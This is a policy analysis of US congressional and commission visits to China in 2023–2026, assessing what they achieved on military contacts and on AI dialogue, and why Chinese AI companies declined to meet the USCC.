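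This history only partly supports the members' case. It does not show that the suspension caused the near miss. Smith was still complaining about close encounters in September 2025, almost two years after the contacts resumed, so talking evidently does not stop pilots from flying too close. It may, however, keep one bad encounter from becoming a crisis. The suspension also exposed a weakness in the remedy, because contacts that end whenever the two governments quarrel will be missing when both sides most need them. In July 2026, a US defense official said that Washington wants communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics".

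### What AI adds to the case

Smith's only explanation of how AI increases the danger was that one side might misjudge what the other can do. AI could make such misjudgments more likely because satellite images can show how many missile silos and ships a country has, but not how much authority a drone's software has to choose a target. A rival that does not know this may assume the worst and prepare for it.

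AI can also make an incident harder to interpret. If an unmanned boat rams a destroyer, the destroyer's captain has to consider whether the cause was a deliberate order, a software fault or a hacker. Probably only the boat's owner knows, so the captain needs a way to ask and a reason to believe the answer. If both sides use automated weapons, the exchange of fire could be over before anyone can use a hotline. It would be more useful for them to discuss beforehand where each side lets such systems operate and when a person must approve an attack.

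AI errors could do the most harm in command systems, the networks that gather warnings and carry orders. An AI system that sorts radar and satellite data might mistake a harmless launch for an attack and leave leaders only minutes to react. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that both countries understood "on some level" the challenges AI brings to command and control, "particularly in the nuclear arena" (The Washington Times, 2024). Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

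China has had its own reasons to hold back. According to Smith's summary of its position on nuclear talks, China said it was not yet a power on the American scale, so talks were not worth having. A country with far fewer warheads may also feel safer if its rival is unsure what it has. The same logic could apply to military AI, since disclosing a system's limits might help an enemy defeat it. But Campbell thought China might be willing to discuss AI even while it refused to discuss the size of its arsenal. Before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the two sides could agree on measures to prevent accidents with military AI without unrealistic limits on new technology. If that is right, Smith's delegation may have passed over one of the easier ways to start the military talks it wanted.

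### What the members said they had achieved

The best-known verdict on the trip is Smith's remark that the two countries were "still talking past each other". He made it at the September 23 press conference, after the delegation had met Li, Dong and He but before it met Wang. He was describing relations in general. He said each side had to be willing to say where it was coming from and ask the same of the other, and "we're not even at that point yet".

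By November Smith sounded more positive. He told the CSIS audience that he had felt "a legitimate back and forth dialogue" with everyone he talked to, unlike earlier meetings at which Chinese officials had come to lecture. This time, he said, they had been open to the conversation, though they had not necessarily agreed with him. Both judgments can be true, since officials may listen politely without moving closer to agreement. Smith also had reason to remember the trip favorably, because he had organized it and wanted others to follow.

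None of the members said that China had made a commitment on military contacts or AI. In their closing statement, they called the candid discussions "a positive step" and said they hoped the visit would "pave the way for future delegations". Smith told reporters in Shanghai that his biggest takeaway was how much business the two economies still did despite the tariff war, citing the spread of McDonald's in China.

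In November he said the trip and its results had given pause to some of the more "China-bashing" people in Washington. But in the same answer he complained that the House had not sat since September 19 and that he had not seen his colleagues, so he had little basis for judging their views. He also called the meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea at the end of October "vastly more important" than his own visit.

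The delegation toured a smartphone factory, and in December Smith cited it to attack the idea that the United States could keep its lead by guarding its research because the rest of the world couldn't catch up. "I think that's stupid," he said. "They've got smart people doing smart things." His criticism applies to AI as much as to phones. But the episode is weak evidence that travel corrects members' beliefs, because Smith already opposed cutting economic ties with China and the factory seems to have confirmed his view.

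### Whether any channel opened afterward

The two militaries were already talking again when the delegation arrived. Dong and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had held their first call earlier in September 2025, Transport Topics reported. It was unclear how often lower-ranking officers spoke, and Smith did not address the question when journalists asked him in Beijing. In November he was still saying that Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff should talk with their Chinese counterparts. Baumgartner said in December that there was no frequent contact down the chain of command.

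Contact had improved by the following summer, according to the Pentagon. In July 2026 a deputy assistant secretary, also named Smith, spoke at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the founding of the People's Liberation Army. The speech, which the Department of War published as *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, described military relations as stronger than they had been in years and said the two sides were repairing "a once-broken military-to-military channel". It credited Hegseth's leadership, exchanges between defense attachés and regular senior-level talks, but did not mention the House visit.

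A Pentagon official naturally praises the Pentagon's own leaders, so that omission alone would not rule out a contribution from Congress. But the official traced the progress back eighteen months, to about January 2025, eight months before Smith's delegation reached Beijing, so at most the members supported an effort that the executive branch had already begun. The speech also mainly describes contacts between senior officials and attachés, so it is unclear whether the commanders of ships and aircraft now talk to each other, as Baumgartner wanted.

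The speech does not mention AI either, and there is no public sign that officers from the two sides have discussed how their forces use it. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea, five weeks after the House visit. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks on it had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS. Later that month, Hegseth said the two governments had agreed in Beijing to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*), but he did not say what the guardrails would cover.

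No official on either side has credited the House delegation with that agreement, and nothing else on record connects the two. The months without talks on AI also make a direct effect unlikely. A year after the trip, Khanna returned to the subject at a hearing in Washington on a binding US-China agreement against catastrophic AI risks. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) announced the hearing as the first of its kind.

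## The Senate visits of 2026

Five senators visited Shanghai and Beijing in the first week of May 2026, days before President Trump arrived in China for a summit with Xi Jinping. Steve Daines led three fellow Republicans (Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Mike Lee of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas) and one Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington state. Daines's office presented the trip as a look at Chinese technology, which had not been the main purpose of Schumer's delegation or Smith's. But the office did not mention AI in its account of the senators' meetings with Chinese leaders. The clearest evidence that AI mattered to the trip is a television interview Daines gave after returning.

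### How the trip came to precede the summit

Daines at first planned for the senators to visit China after Trump. On March 11, when Trump still expected to go later that month, Daines said a bipartisan group would go in May to study China's infrastructure and "innovation ecosystem", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Ally to Lead High-Level Senate Delegation to China in May* (2026). He wanted the senators to ride the high-speed train from Shanghai to Beijing.

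The trip had apparently been postponed once. Work on it began in 2025, with late March as the original date, according to ABS News Service's *US Senator Daines to Visit China Ahead of Trump–Xi Summit* (2026). Devdiscourse's *U.S. Senator Steve Daines Leads Bipartisan Mission to China* attributes the postponement to the conflict with Iran, which had begun on February 28. Trump's visit was then delayed until mid-May, so the senators reached Beijing a week before him.

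Their timing just before the summit therefore owed much to chance. Diao Daming, a professor of US studies at Renmin University in Beijing, said the visit came at "an important preparatory stage" and could convey positions before the leaders met (Mo, 2026, *Beijing calls for practical cooperation as US senators visit China*). The visit may have served that purpose, but if Trump had kept to his first date, the same senators would have arrived after the summit, with the same interest in Chinese innovation. The timing alone is weak evidence that either government designed the visit as preparation.

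### Shanghai and Beijing

The senators were in China by May 4, when Daines's office announced the trip in *Daines Leads Delegation of U.S. Senators to China* (2026), subtitled "Trip will focus on Chinese Technology and Domestic Innovation". They were to visit "various tech businesses in Shanghai and Beijing" and meet Chinese officials. On May 5 they met Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, who had also received Smith's delegation. Gong spoke about Shanghai's ties with American cities, trade and investment, and exchanges in culture, education and sports, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Mayor highlights friendship city ties in meeting with US senators* (2026).

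The names of the technology businesses do not appear in the announcement or in the Chinese and American accounts of the trip. The only technology stop that can be identified is ShanghaiTech University. Daines, Fischer, Cantwell and Lee met its president, Feng Donglai, and toured two of its facilities, according to the university's *University leadership meets with US Senators* (2026). These were a studio for "artificial reality" and SHINE, a powerful X-ray laser of the kind scientists use to study matter at the scale of atoms.

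The university did not say whether anyone discussed AI. The senators saw advanced Chinese science there, but an X-ray laser has little to do with language models or their risks, so the stop is not evidence that they learned about Chinese AI. They may have learned more at the companies, but without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether those companies built AI models, chips or electric cars.

In Beijing, the US-China Business Council and the American Chamber of Commerce in China, whose members deal with both countries' trade restrictions, hosted a dinner for the delegation and American businesspeople. The conversation was off the record, according to AmCham China's *US Senate Delegation Meets Beijing Business Community*, so it adds nothing to the public evidence on AI.

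The senators held all their official meetings on May 7, seeing Premier Li Qiang, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Zhao Leji, the chairman of the National People's Congress. Reuters (2026) reported that Daines told Wang "we want to de-escalate, not decouple" and said he hoped the summit would produce orders for Boeing jets, since China had bought none for about nine years.

### Four senators or five

Accounts differ on how many senators met the Chinese leaders. *US Senate delegation meets top officials in Beijing* (2026), a briefing from the research firm Trivium China, gives the number as five. Daines also told Fox News a week later that he had met Li and Wang with "a bipartisan delegation of five U.S. senators", according to his office's *Daines Reacts to Trump’s Historic China Visit*. But the readout his office issued on the day of the meetings lists four senators and omits Lee.

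The table shows which senators the hosts or Daines's office named at three of the stops. It gives two dates for the dinner because AmCham China places it on May 7, while the US-China Business Council's *USCBC, AmCham China Co-Host Beijing Dinner Welcoming Congressional Delegation* (2026) is dated May 6.

| Stop | Date | Senators named |
|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech University | Early May | Daines, Cantwell, Fischer, Lee |
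| Business dinner, Beijing | May 6 or 7 | Daines, Cantwell, Fischer |
| Official meetings, Beijing | May 7 | Daines, Cantwell, Fischer, Moran |

Most likely all five traveled to China, but Lee left early or stayed away from the official meetings. The reason for his absence is not public. The readout is better evidence than the reports of five, because Daines's office wrote it that day and named each participant. The other reports may repeat the announced size of the delegation. Counts of Daines's trips to China also vary. His office called this his seventh since his election to Congress, and nine days later he called it his eighth as a senator.

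### The announcement and the readout compared

Daines's office and the senators described the trip four times within ten days, with a different emphasis each time.

| Statement | What it covers | Main subjects | Mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, May 4 | The whole trip | Technology businesses, innovation, competition | No |
| Readout, May 7 | The three official meetings | Fentanyl, Iran, supply chains, farm trade, Boeing | No |
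| Remarks to reporters, May 11 | The meetings and hopes for the summit | Boeing, beef, soybeans, grain | No |
| CNBC interview, May 13 | The whole trip and the summit | Trade, fentanyl, Chinese innovation | Yes |

In the announcement, Daines said the United States had to understand China's "innovation ecosystem" to compete with it. The phrase probably covers AI along with much else, but he did not single AI out or mention its risks. He also did not say he aimed to warn Chinese officials about loss of control or ask for guardrails.

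Three days later, the Office of Senator Steve Daines' *Readout of Daines’ Congressional Delegation Trip to China* barely touched on technology. It listed the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, supply chain security, and a proposed Chinese purchase of Boeing aircraft. It also named nine farm and seafood products that the senators wanted to sell in China, including potatoes, cherries and grain sorghum. The closest subject to AI was supply chains, which could include chips or the rare earths used in electronics, but the readout gave no details.

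The subject changed partly because the two documents differ in scope. The announcement described the whole week, while the readout covers only the three meetings on the last full day. The readout doesn't cover the visits to laboratories and companies, so its omissions are not evidence of what the senators saw or discussed there.

The readout from Daines's office is incomplete even as a record of the meetings. According to Lee and Bu (2026), China's state broadcaster reported that Li warned Daines about Taiwan, calling it "the first red line in China–U.S. relations that must not be crossed". Chen (2026) also reported the warning. Daines's office left out Taiwan, the point the premier considered most important, so it could also have left out an exchange about AI.

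The comparison with Taiwan is limited. Taiwan was China's complaint, and a senator hoping for a friendly summit had good reason not to publicize it. A request for cooperation on AI safety would have come from the senators themselves, and at least some voters would have welcomed it. The readout mentioned cherries and potatoes, so lack of space is not a good explanation for leaving out AI. The omission is therefore fairly good evidence that the senators did not make AI one of their main requests, though someone may still have mentioned it.

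The senators' home states help explain what they did ask for. Montana and Nebraska raise beef cattle, Kansas grows wheat and sorghum, and Washington state grows apples and cherries and has Boeing's largest factories. A senator who wins a sale for local farmers can point to it at the next election. An understanding about how Chinese laboratories test their models would be harder to explain to voters, and harder to obtain because a senator cannot negotiate one.

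### What the senators said on their return

Daines, Moran and Fischer spoke to Semafor mostly about trade. On Monday, May 11, Daines summed up his hopes for the summit as "Boeing, beef and beans". Moran wanted China to buy more soybeans and sorghum because American farmers were struggling to cover their costs. He said the Chinese had received the senators well and seemed open to buying more. Fischer had raised "a number of times" the registrations that American exporters need, which she thought China was holding back.

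Moran was also interested in a proposed US-Chinese Board of Trade, which he thought could let "non-sensitive transactions" go ahead more routinely. Advanced AI chips would presumably not be included. Many in Congress were unsure whether Trump could reach any agreement on export controls during his visit, and the senators do not seem to have gained any special knowledge of his plans from their trip.

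Two days later Daines did mention AI. In *Daines Previews President Trump’s Historic China Visit on CNBC* (Office of Senator Steve Daines, 2026), he said that one purpose of the trip, besides meeting the leadership, was to make sure senators saw Chinese innovation for themselves. He gave biotechnology, AI, chips and car manufacturing as examples and called what was happening "jaw-dropping". AI was therefore part of what he wanted his colleagues to see, but he was describing Chinese technology in general rather than the itinerary, so his remarks do not establish that they visited an AI company.

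After the visit, Daines said Chinese companies were advancing so quickly that American businesses needed to be allowed to operate in China and compete with them. He had held broadly similar views before he left, so his remarks are not evidence that the trip changed his mind. A change in the views of the other four would be better evidence of the trip's influence. Moran and Fischer did not discuss Chinese technology in their published comments to Semafor. Cantwell discussed AI diplomacy in her September letter to Trump, but the letter alone does not establish that the trip prompted her to do so.

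Daines expected the summit to produce no breakthrough on AI, which he called "a tough issue". He thought the two governments might instead set up "a framework or some kind of dialogue" to keep "these two technology superpowers" engaged. Hegseth later described a similar outcome, an agreement to keep discussing whether to set guardrails. But Daines was responding to the program's earlier discussion of AI, and he did not say that he had proposed such a dialogue to Li or Wang. He might have picked up the idea in Beijing, in Washington or from the news.

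### The August trip to Hangzhou and Guangzhou

The good mood after the May summit soon faded. In late June Daines criticized both governments for returning to retaliation. China had just put export controls on ten American companies, including two rare-earth producers, and the Pentagon had blacklisted several Chinese technology companies. Daines called these "unfortunate developments" and said he had hoped to avoid this escalation (Seth, 2026, *US, China should de-escalate from tit-for-tat actions, US lawmaker says*).

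Daines returned to China on August 26, apparently as the only member of Congress on the trip. The fullest account is *特朗普“密友”戴安斯再度访华* (2026), from 澎湃新闻, a Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper. The headline calls Daines a "close friend" of Trump. Ambassador David Perdue joined him in Hangzhou, where they met the governor of Zhejiang province and visited Zhejiang University and four companies.

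This time Chinese officials published the companies' names: Enhe Technology, Lingban Technology, Diwei'er Space Technology and Qunhe Technology (known abroad as Manycore). Lingban, which sells smart glasses under the Rokid brand, showed Daines and Perdue its latest AI glasses. The demonstration is the best-documented contact between a member of Congress and a Chinese AI product on any of the trips since 2023. Razdan reported that Chinese technology firms had turned down the USCC only a month earlier.

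The visitors could learn from the glasses how quickly Chinese companies turn AI into consumer goods, but they would have learned much less about the most capable models or what developers do to keep those models under control. McCallum and Featherston, who want members to travel more, warn that a worthwhile visit has to go beyond "a curated itinerary of showcase development". Daines's published stops fit that description fairly well, although he may have had franker conversations during the trip.

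On August 29 Daines went on to Guangzhou and visited the headquarters of EHang, a maker of pilotless passenger aircraft. He and his wife took a ride in one. He said such machines were turning the flying cars that Americans of his generation had seen in childhood cartoons into reality. Daines had worked in Guangzhou in the 1990s for Procter & Gamble, which had its base next door to what is now EHang's headquarters.

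A couple of weeks after his return, Daines told Fox News that he had just been in Hangzhou, the home city of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, and that Americans "need to be gold medalists in the AI race". DeepSeek is not among the four companies on the published list, and his remark is not evidence that he went there. He also argued that AI is too complex for the government to understand or regulate, according to his office. He used the trip to argue for competition and against regulation, though another traveler could have visited the same companies and returned to argue for guardrails.

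### Daines as a go-between

Reporters and Chinese scholars often describe Daines as an informal go-between, meaning he carries messages between the two leaderships without the authority to commit either. He is unusually qualified for the role: he worked for Procter & Gamble in China for six years, sits on the Senate committees for foreign relations and finance, and is close to Trump. He is also an old friend of Perdue, who worked in Hong Kong in the same years and entered the Senate with him after the 2014 election.

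Daines's role dates from Trump's first term, when, according to 澎湃新闻, he took part in the trade negotiations with China. He and Perdue, then also a senator, spoke with Trump, the Treasury secretary and the US trade representative before traveling to China in 2019. Chinese officials therefore probably took what the two senators said as a guide to the President's thinking.

In March 2025, Daines became the first member of Congress to visit Beijing after Trump's return to office, according to the Associated Press' *US senator and Trump supporter Daines meets Chinese Vice Premier He* (2025). Trump had stressed fentanyl when the two met in the Oval Office beforehand, and Daines made it the focus of his talks. He told his hosts about a father in Butte, Montana, who had found his son dead in the yard, and insisted that fentanyl was the real reason for Trump's new tariffs, not an excuse for them.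 He described his purpose as being "able to clearly communicate President Trump's policies", according to Everett's *What Steve Daines told Chinese leaders about Trump* (2025).

The US embassy backed up this part of Daines's account, which matters because he could exaggerate his closeness to the President. According to Newsday, the embassy posted on X that Daines had conveyed Trump's call for China to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients. The post does not make him a formal envoy, but it does show that American diplomats were content for Beijing to hear the message as Trump's.

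The trip also served American business. Daines brought senior executives from seven companies to his March 23 meeting with Li, including the heads of Qualcomm, Pfizer and Cargill. Li did not meet other foreign chief executives after that year's business summit in Beijing, according to Chen's *Pro-Trump senator meets Chinese Premier Li with US company executives*, so going with Daines gave them unusual access. Qualcomm designs chips and had an obvious interest in technology controls. The executives told Li about their "current challenges", according to *Senator Daines Meets with Chinese Premier Li Qiang*, published by the senator's office, which does not say whether those included export controls or AI.

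Meeting senior Chinese officials did not guarantee results. On that trip Daines asked Vice Premier He Lifeng to renew nearly 400 expired licenses for American meat processors, and Daines was still asking in May 2026, fourteen months later. He reported more progress on fentanyl and said American drug-enforcement officers in Beijing were getting better cooperation. But Trump had also imposed tariffs over fentanyl, which gave China more reason to act than a senator's appeal did.

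The case for Daines's role in August 2026 is weaker. According to 澎湃新闻, an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that he had been passing messages before the leaders' meetings and helping to narrow differences on the main summit issues. But the most senior Chinese official he is known to have met on that trip was a provincial governor, who would not normally settle the agenda for a summit in Washington.

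AI could have been among the issues, since it was expected to be an important subject when Trump and Xi met on September 24, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). But no one has publicly attributed a message or proposal on AI to Daines, and the two governments had a more direct channel. On August 26, the day Daines's visit began, Perdue met Wang Yi in Beijing and discussed preparations for the next high-level meetings. As ambassador, Perdue could speak for the United States, and by Daines's own account he was only a text message or phone call away from Trump.

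## What the Chinese side says and whom it lets visitors meet

Chinese ministries and state media publish their own accounts of meetings with members of Congress. Their English-language accounts of eleven meetings during the visits of October 2023, September 2025 and May 2026 do not mention AI. In those meetings, Chinese leaders mainly asked for caution over Taiwan, a more favorable view of China in Congress, and more visits.

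The access visitors get is more revealing about AI. Senior leaders received all three delegations. But in July 2026, some of China's leading technology companies did not meet the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, even though it had asked specifically to see people from the AI industry. There are several plausible explanations, and the public evidence does not show which is correct.

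### What Chinese leaders asked for

The table gives the main request or theme in each Chinese account.

| Date | Chinese official | Main request or theme | Taiwan mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2023 | President Xi Jinping | Coexistence, more contact between legislatures | No |
| October 9, 2023 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | Respect for China's interests and "development rights" | Yes |
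| September 21, 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | A "correct" view of China in Congress | No |
| September 22, 2025 | Defense Minister Dong Jun | Fewer constraints on military ties | No |
| September 22, 2025 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Help from Congress with dialogue | No |
| September 23, 2025 | Zhao Leji, head of the legislature | More visits by members | Yes |
| September 23, 2025 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | An "objective" view of China, more visits | Yes |
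| September 24, 2025 | Beijing Mayor Yin Yong | Exchanges between cities | No |
| May 7, 2026 | Premier Li Qiang | Stable trade, caution in Congress | Yes |
| May 7, 2026 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | Correcting misperceptions of China | No |
| May 7, 2026 | Zhao Leji, head of the legislature | More visits by members | Yes |

Most of the requests concern things Congress can influence. In September 2025 Li wanted Congress to view China "in a correct way", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls on U.S. Congress to facilitate bilateral exchanges, cooperation* (2025). In May 2026 he asked it to handle matters involving China "with caution", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. should strive for more practical achievements* (2026). Congress can pass sanctions, restrict trade and press for arms sales to Taiwan, so Li has good reason to court its members.

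Dong made a more specific request of the House Armed Services Committee, on which three of his four visitors sat. *China, US should avoid conflict, defense chief says* (Jiang, 2025) reported that he asked it to "remove distractions and constraints" on military ties. Dong did not publicly identify the constraints, but he may have had in mind some provisions of the annual defense bill, which the committee helps write. Adam Smith told the CSIS audience in November 2025 that the bill always contains what he and his staff call "China bad" provisions.

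Zhao wanted more contact between the two legislatures. Xinhua's *China's top legislator meets US congressional delegation* (2025) reports that he invited more members of Congress to China in 2025, and its *China's top legislator welcomes more US lawmakers to visit China* (2026) reports that he did so again in 2026. Xi had given Chuck Schumer's group the same message in 2023, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). These invitations contrast with the sanctions China has imposed on at least nine members.

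Wang focused on how Americans see China. He hoped the House members would "understand China accurately, view China objectively", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with Delegation from the House of Representatives* (2025). In 2026 he told the senators that correcting misperceptions was like getting the first button of a shirt right. He also hoped they would see "the new momentum of China's development" and "explore new areas of cooperation", according to the ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with Delegation from the Senate of the Congress* (2026).

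Those last two phrases are probably as close as any of the eleven accounts comes to mentioning AI. Steve Daines also wanted his colleagues to see Chinese technology, so that they would learn how to compete with China. Wang hoped they would go home with a better opinion of the country.

Taiwan came up in five of the eleven accounts, and usually one or two officials raised it on behalf of the rest. In September 2025 Li's published remarks did not include it, but Zhao and Wang both raised it two days later. The day after Li's red-line warning to Daines in May 2026, China Daily's editorial *US should reciprocate China's readiness to work to stabilize and improve relations* (2026) told Washington to stop sending "wrong signals" to supporters of Taiwan's independence.

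Mayors kept to local subjects. Beijing is home to many of China's AI developers, but its mayor, Yin Yong, talked to the House members about urban governance, social services and exchanges between cities, according to Beijing Daily's *Yin Yong Meets with Delegation from the House of Representatives* (2025). Shanghai's mayor covered similar subjects with Daines's group in 2026.

### How the two sides' accounts differ

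Each side tends to leave out what the other complained about. In the Chinese account of Schumer's meeting with Xi, the senators thank their hosts for their hospitality and call China's prosperity "good for the American people". The account refers to fentanyl as "drug trafficking" and lists it among several subjects on which the senators want to cooperate. It omits their complaints about human rights and detained Americans.

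The Chinese account also omits Schumer's appeal over the Hamas attack, although Moritsugu reported that Schumer publicly thanked China that day for its stronger statement. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the conflict in its account of Wang's meeting, but says only that Wang explained China's position. The Chinese versions do not show that the senators had asked for anything or that China had given way.

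In 2025 the House members pushed Li for more dialogue between the two militaries, and he welcomed their "icebreaking trip", according to Michigan Public (2025). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the request nor Li's remark. But China had not rejected either point. Wang called the visit "an ice-breaking journey" two days later, and Dong asked both militaries to keep their channels open.

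Dong also wanted to prevent "misunderstandings and miscalculations". Smith told journalists the next day that he had a similar worry about AI. But officials use Dong's phrase about all kinds of military relations, and the Chinese account does not link it to AI.

There is less overlap on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for stable, sustainable Sino-US trade ties* (2025) reports that Vice Premier He wanted candid communication and Congress's help in keeping channels open, but it mentions none of the members' own requests.

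In May 2026, Senator Steve Daines's office left Li's warning on Taiwan out of its account, and the Chinese accounts did not mention Boeing jets, farm exports or the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Wang's ministry said only that the senators gave their impressions of China and that both sides discussed "international and regional issues of common concern", which presumably included Iran.

Given this pattern, AI was most likely a minor subject at these meetings, since neither side's account mentions it. The Americans had reason to publicize any request they made on AI, and Chinese leaders would probably have publicized a complaint about, for example, chip controls, as they did with Taiwan. A brief exchange could still have gone unrecorded.

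Chinese officials do raise AI with other Americans, as they did with Trump in South Korea and with the health-security group that visited in August 2025. They may regard AI as a subject for presidents and specialists, and Congress mainly as a source of laws on Taiwan and trade.

### What Beijing gains from the visits

Smith said that Chinese officials were "very anxious" to host a bipartisan delegation. He thought this was because they wanted a better relationship. In 2023 the president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), the official host of Schumer's delegation, met the group at the airport in Shanghai. One of the institute's vice presidents stayed with the senators throughout the visit, according to CPIFA (2023).

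Chinese scholars mostly describe the benefit of these visits as influencing opinion in Congress. Lyu Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, said lawmakers could take China's "real voice" back to Washington, according to Asia News Network's *China visit by US lawmakers expands dialogue* (2025). He also favored regular dialogue between the two legislatures. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, credited Xi and Trump with improving relations and treated the House visit as part of that improvement.

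Before Schumer's visit, Diao Daming of Renmin University said the United States should turn its promises into action and stop "suppressing China" while holding talks with it, according to China Daily's *US lawmakers' visit seen as new window for dialogue* (2023). The article doesn't discuss AI directly, but it lists US sanctions on China's chip industry among the strains between the two countries. Diao was warmer in 2026, when he took the presence of Democrats in Daines's group as a sign that both parties still valued communication, Mo reported.

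Beijing also values Daines for his closeness to Trump. Trivium China said Beijing sees him as "a useful backchannel to Washington". The South China Morning Post, in its headline on Chen's report, called Li's and Wang's requests to Daines a "wish list". Their main request was for "stable and predictable" trade.

These scholars were speaking to state media, and some work for state institutions, so their comments are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of its private calculations. But their comments match what Chinese leaders asked for in the meetings. None of the scholars suggested in these articles that congressional visits could help the two countries manage AI risks.

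### The commission's trip in July 2026

AI was a larger part of the USCC's plans. The commission left on July 18, 2026, for its first trip to China since 2019, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and was back by July 25. Its chair, Randall Schriver, and vice chair, Mike Kuiken, led the delegation, which had five members according to the Arabic-language news outlet Alhurra (2026).

The group planned to meet American diplomats and companies, and asked to meet Chinese officials, scholars and industry leaders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed AI first among the industries it wanted to hear from, ahead of robotics and biotechnology. Kuiken said that nobody learns how fast a field is moving "from a briefing slide".

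The delegation carried out part of its plan, meeting Chinese officials, think tanks and some Chinese industry representatives. USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026) reports "frank discussions" on AI, biotechnology, the economy and regional security. That list of topics also covers talks with American diplomats and businesses, so it does not show which of them Chinese officials discussed. The commission did not identify the Chinese officials it met or report what any of them said about AI.

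Kuiken said the group had failed to get "many of the meetings we sought", including some with leading Chinese technology companies, and called this "itself a data point". His wording implies that some of the meetings it failed to get were with people outside those companies. He did not name the companies or say whether they had refused or never answered. Razdan called it a refusal and wrote that the visitors had missed a rare inside view of Chinese AI as a result.

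### Why the companies may have stayed away

The commission's record is the most obvious explanation. One of the 28 recommendations in its 2025 report was that Congress consider combining the offices that run export controls and sanctions into one, to counter what the commission called China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of both. *Tightening export controls among recommendations of annual China report*, a trade-policy summary, describes the commission's general stance on China as hardline.

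A company that talked openly to the commission could therefore help bring restrictions on itself. An engineer's remark about which chips the company used, or how it coped without better ones, could end up in a report recommending tighter controls. Denis Simon, an analyst who has long studied Chinese technology, said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. He said Beijing sees risks and little strategic benefit in candid talks between commission members and company executives, according to Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site.

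*The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang Su, 2026), a commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net, also pointed to the commission's record. It responded to news of the failed meetings by recalling that the commission had called for tighter export controls in 2025. The commentary appeared four days after the commission announced its return, so it may be a justification after the fact. The record also cannot fully explain the failed meetings, because Chinese officials knew about it and still let the commission in and met with it.

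Companies may also have declined to meet the commissioners because the visit came as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of improperly using models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. Moonshot's lawyers would have had good reason to keep its staff away from people who report to Congress, and other AI companies may have feared being accused next. This would explain the timing well, but it would less easily explain why a robotics or biotechnology company stayed away, if any did. It also could not explain any refusal made before the accusation became public, and the dates of the replies are unknown.

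The government may also have told companies not to attend. Analysts who spoke to Razdan thought the companies' decision reflected Beijing's "increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy". Large Chinese technology companies depend on the state's goodwill, so even an informal hint from an official could have kept them away. But no official, company or document has publicly confirmed an instruction. If there was one, it did not cover all of Chinese industry, since some industry representatives met the group.

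These explanations can all be true. An official might have advised companies against the meetings because of the commission's record, and the Moonshot dispute might have made the companies more willing to follow that advice. Kuiken was right to call the failed meetings a data point, but Congress can learn little from them until someone establishes who decided against them.

### The comparison with Daines

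A month after the commission left, four companies in Hangzhou hosted Daines, and one showed him its AI glasses. The contrast seems to suggest that Beijing gives friends access that it denies to critics, though the two visits also differed in several other ways.

| | USCC, July 2026 | Daines, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Advisers to Congress | Sitting senator |
| Tie to Trump | None known | Close ally |
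| Approach to China | Tighter controls | More trade, more competition |
| Companion in Hangzhou | None named | US ambassador |
| Moonshot accusation | New | About a month old |
| Companies met | Unnamed, without some leading firms | Four named firms, including a maker of AI glasses |

The companies might have welcomed Daines because he favors trade, because he knows the President, or because the ambassador came too, and Chinese officials may have encouraged them to receive him for any of the same reasons. With only two visits and at least five differences between them, nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome.

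The companies were probably different as well. A company that sells smart glasses benefits from the publicity when a senator tries them on. The developer of a leading AI model has less to gain from a visit and may have more to hide, especially about its chips and training methods. Daines is not known to have visited such a developer in August, so the leading developers might have turned him down too.

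Smith's visit adds little as a third case. His delegation criticized China on several subjects and still met the premier and toured a smartphone factory, which suggests that criticism alone does not rule out all access. But there is no sign that he asked to see an AI company, so his trip does not show how one would have replied. The available cases may also be unrepresentative, because the commission announced its failed requests and other delegations may not have disclosed theirs.

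Better evidence would come from cases that differ in only one respect. If the same companies turned away a senator friendly to China in the same month, the commission's record would look less important. If they received another American critic of China, an order to avoid all such critics would look unlikely. An account from someone inside one of the companies would be more useful than either comparison.

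### What the commission learned and published

Schriver said the group had gone to test its analysis "against the ground truth" and had done so "in several areas". He welcomed his hosts' objections to parts of the commission's annual report and said honest disagreement was more useful than politeness. But he did not name the areas, the objections or any conclusion the commission had changed. The commission's statement on its return also did not identify any of the "firsthand facts" Kuiken had hoped to find.

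The commission published its next major work on AI less than four weeks later, on August 18. Guancha, citing a Reuters article, described it as a report on how China treats data as a national asset. According to the report, American AI companies have used nearly all the training material on the open internet, while China is collecting data from businesses, factories and other physical settings that web crawlers cannot reach. Such data is valuable for training robots and self-driving cars. Chinese companies have also begun offering their own datasets for sale on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing.

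Two of those cities were on the commission's itinerary, but no public source connects the findings with the visit. The report appeared so soon afterward that the commission had probably done most of the research before the trip. Kuiken said the most important recommendation was for Congress to create a national data strategy and study how the government could treat data as an economic asset.

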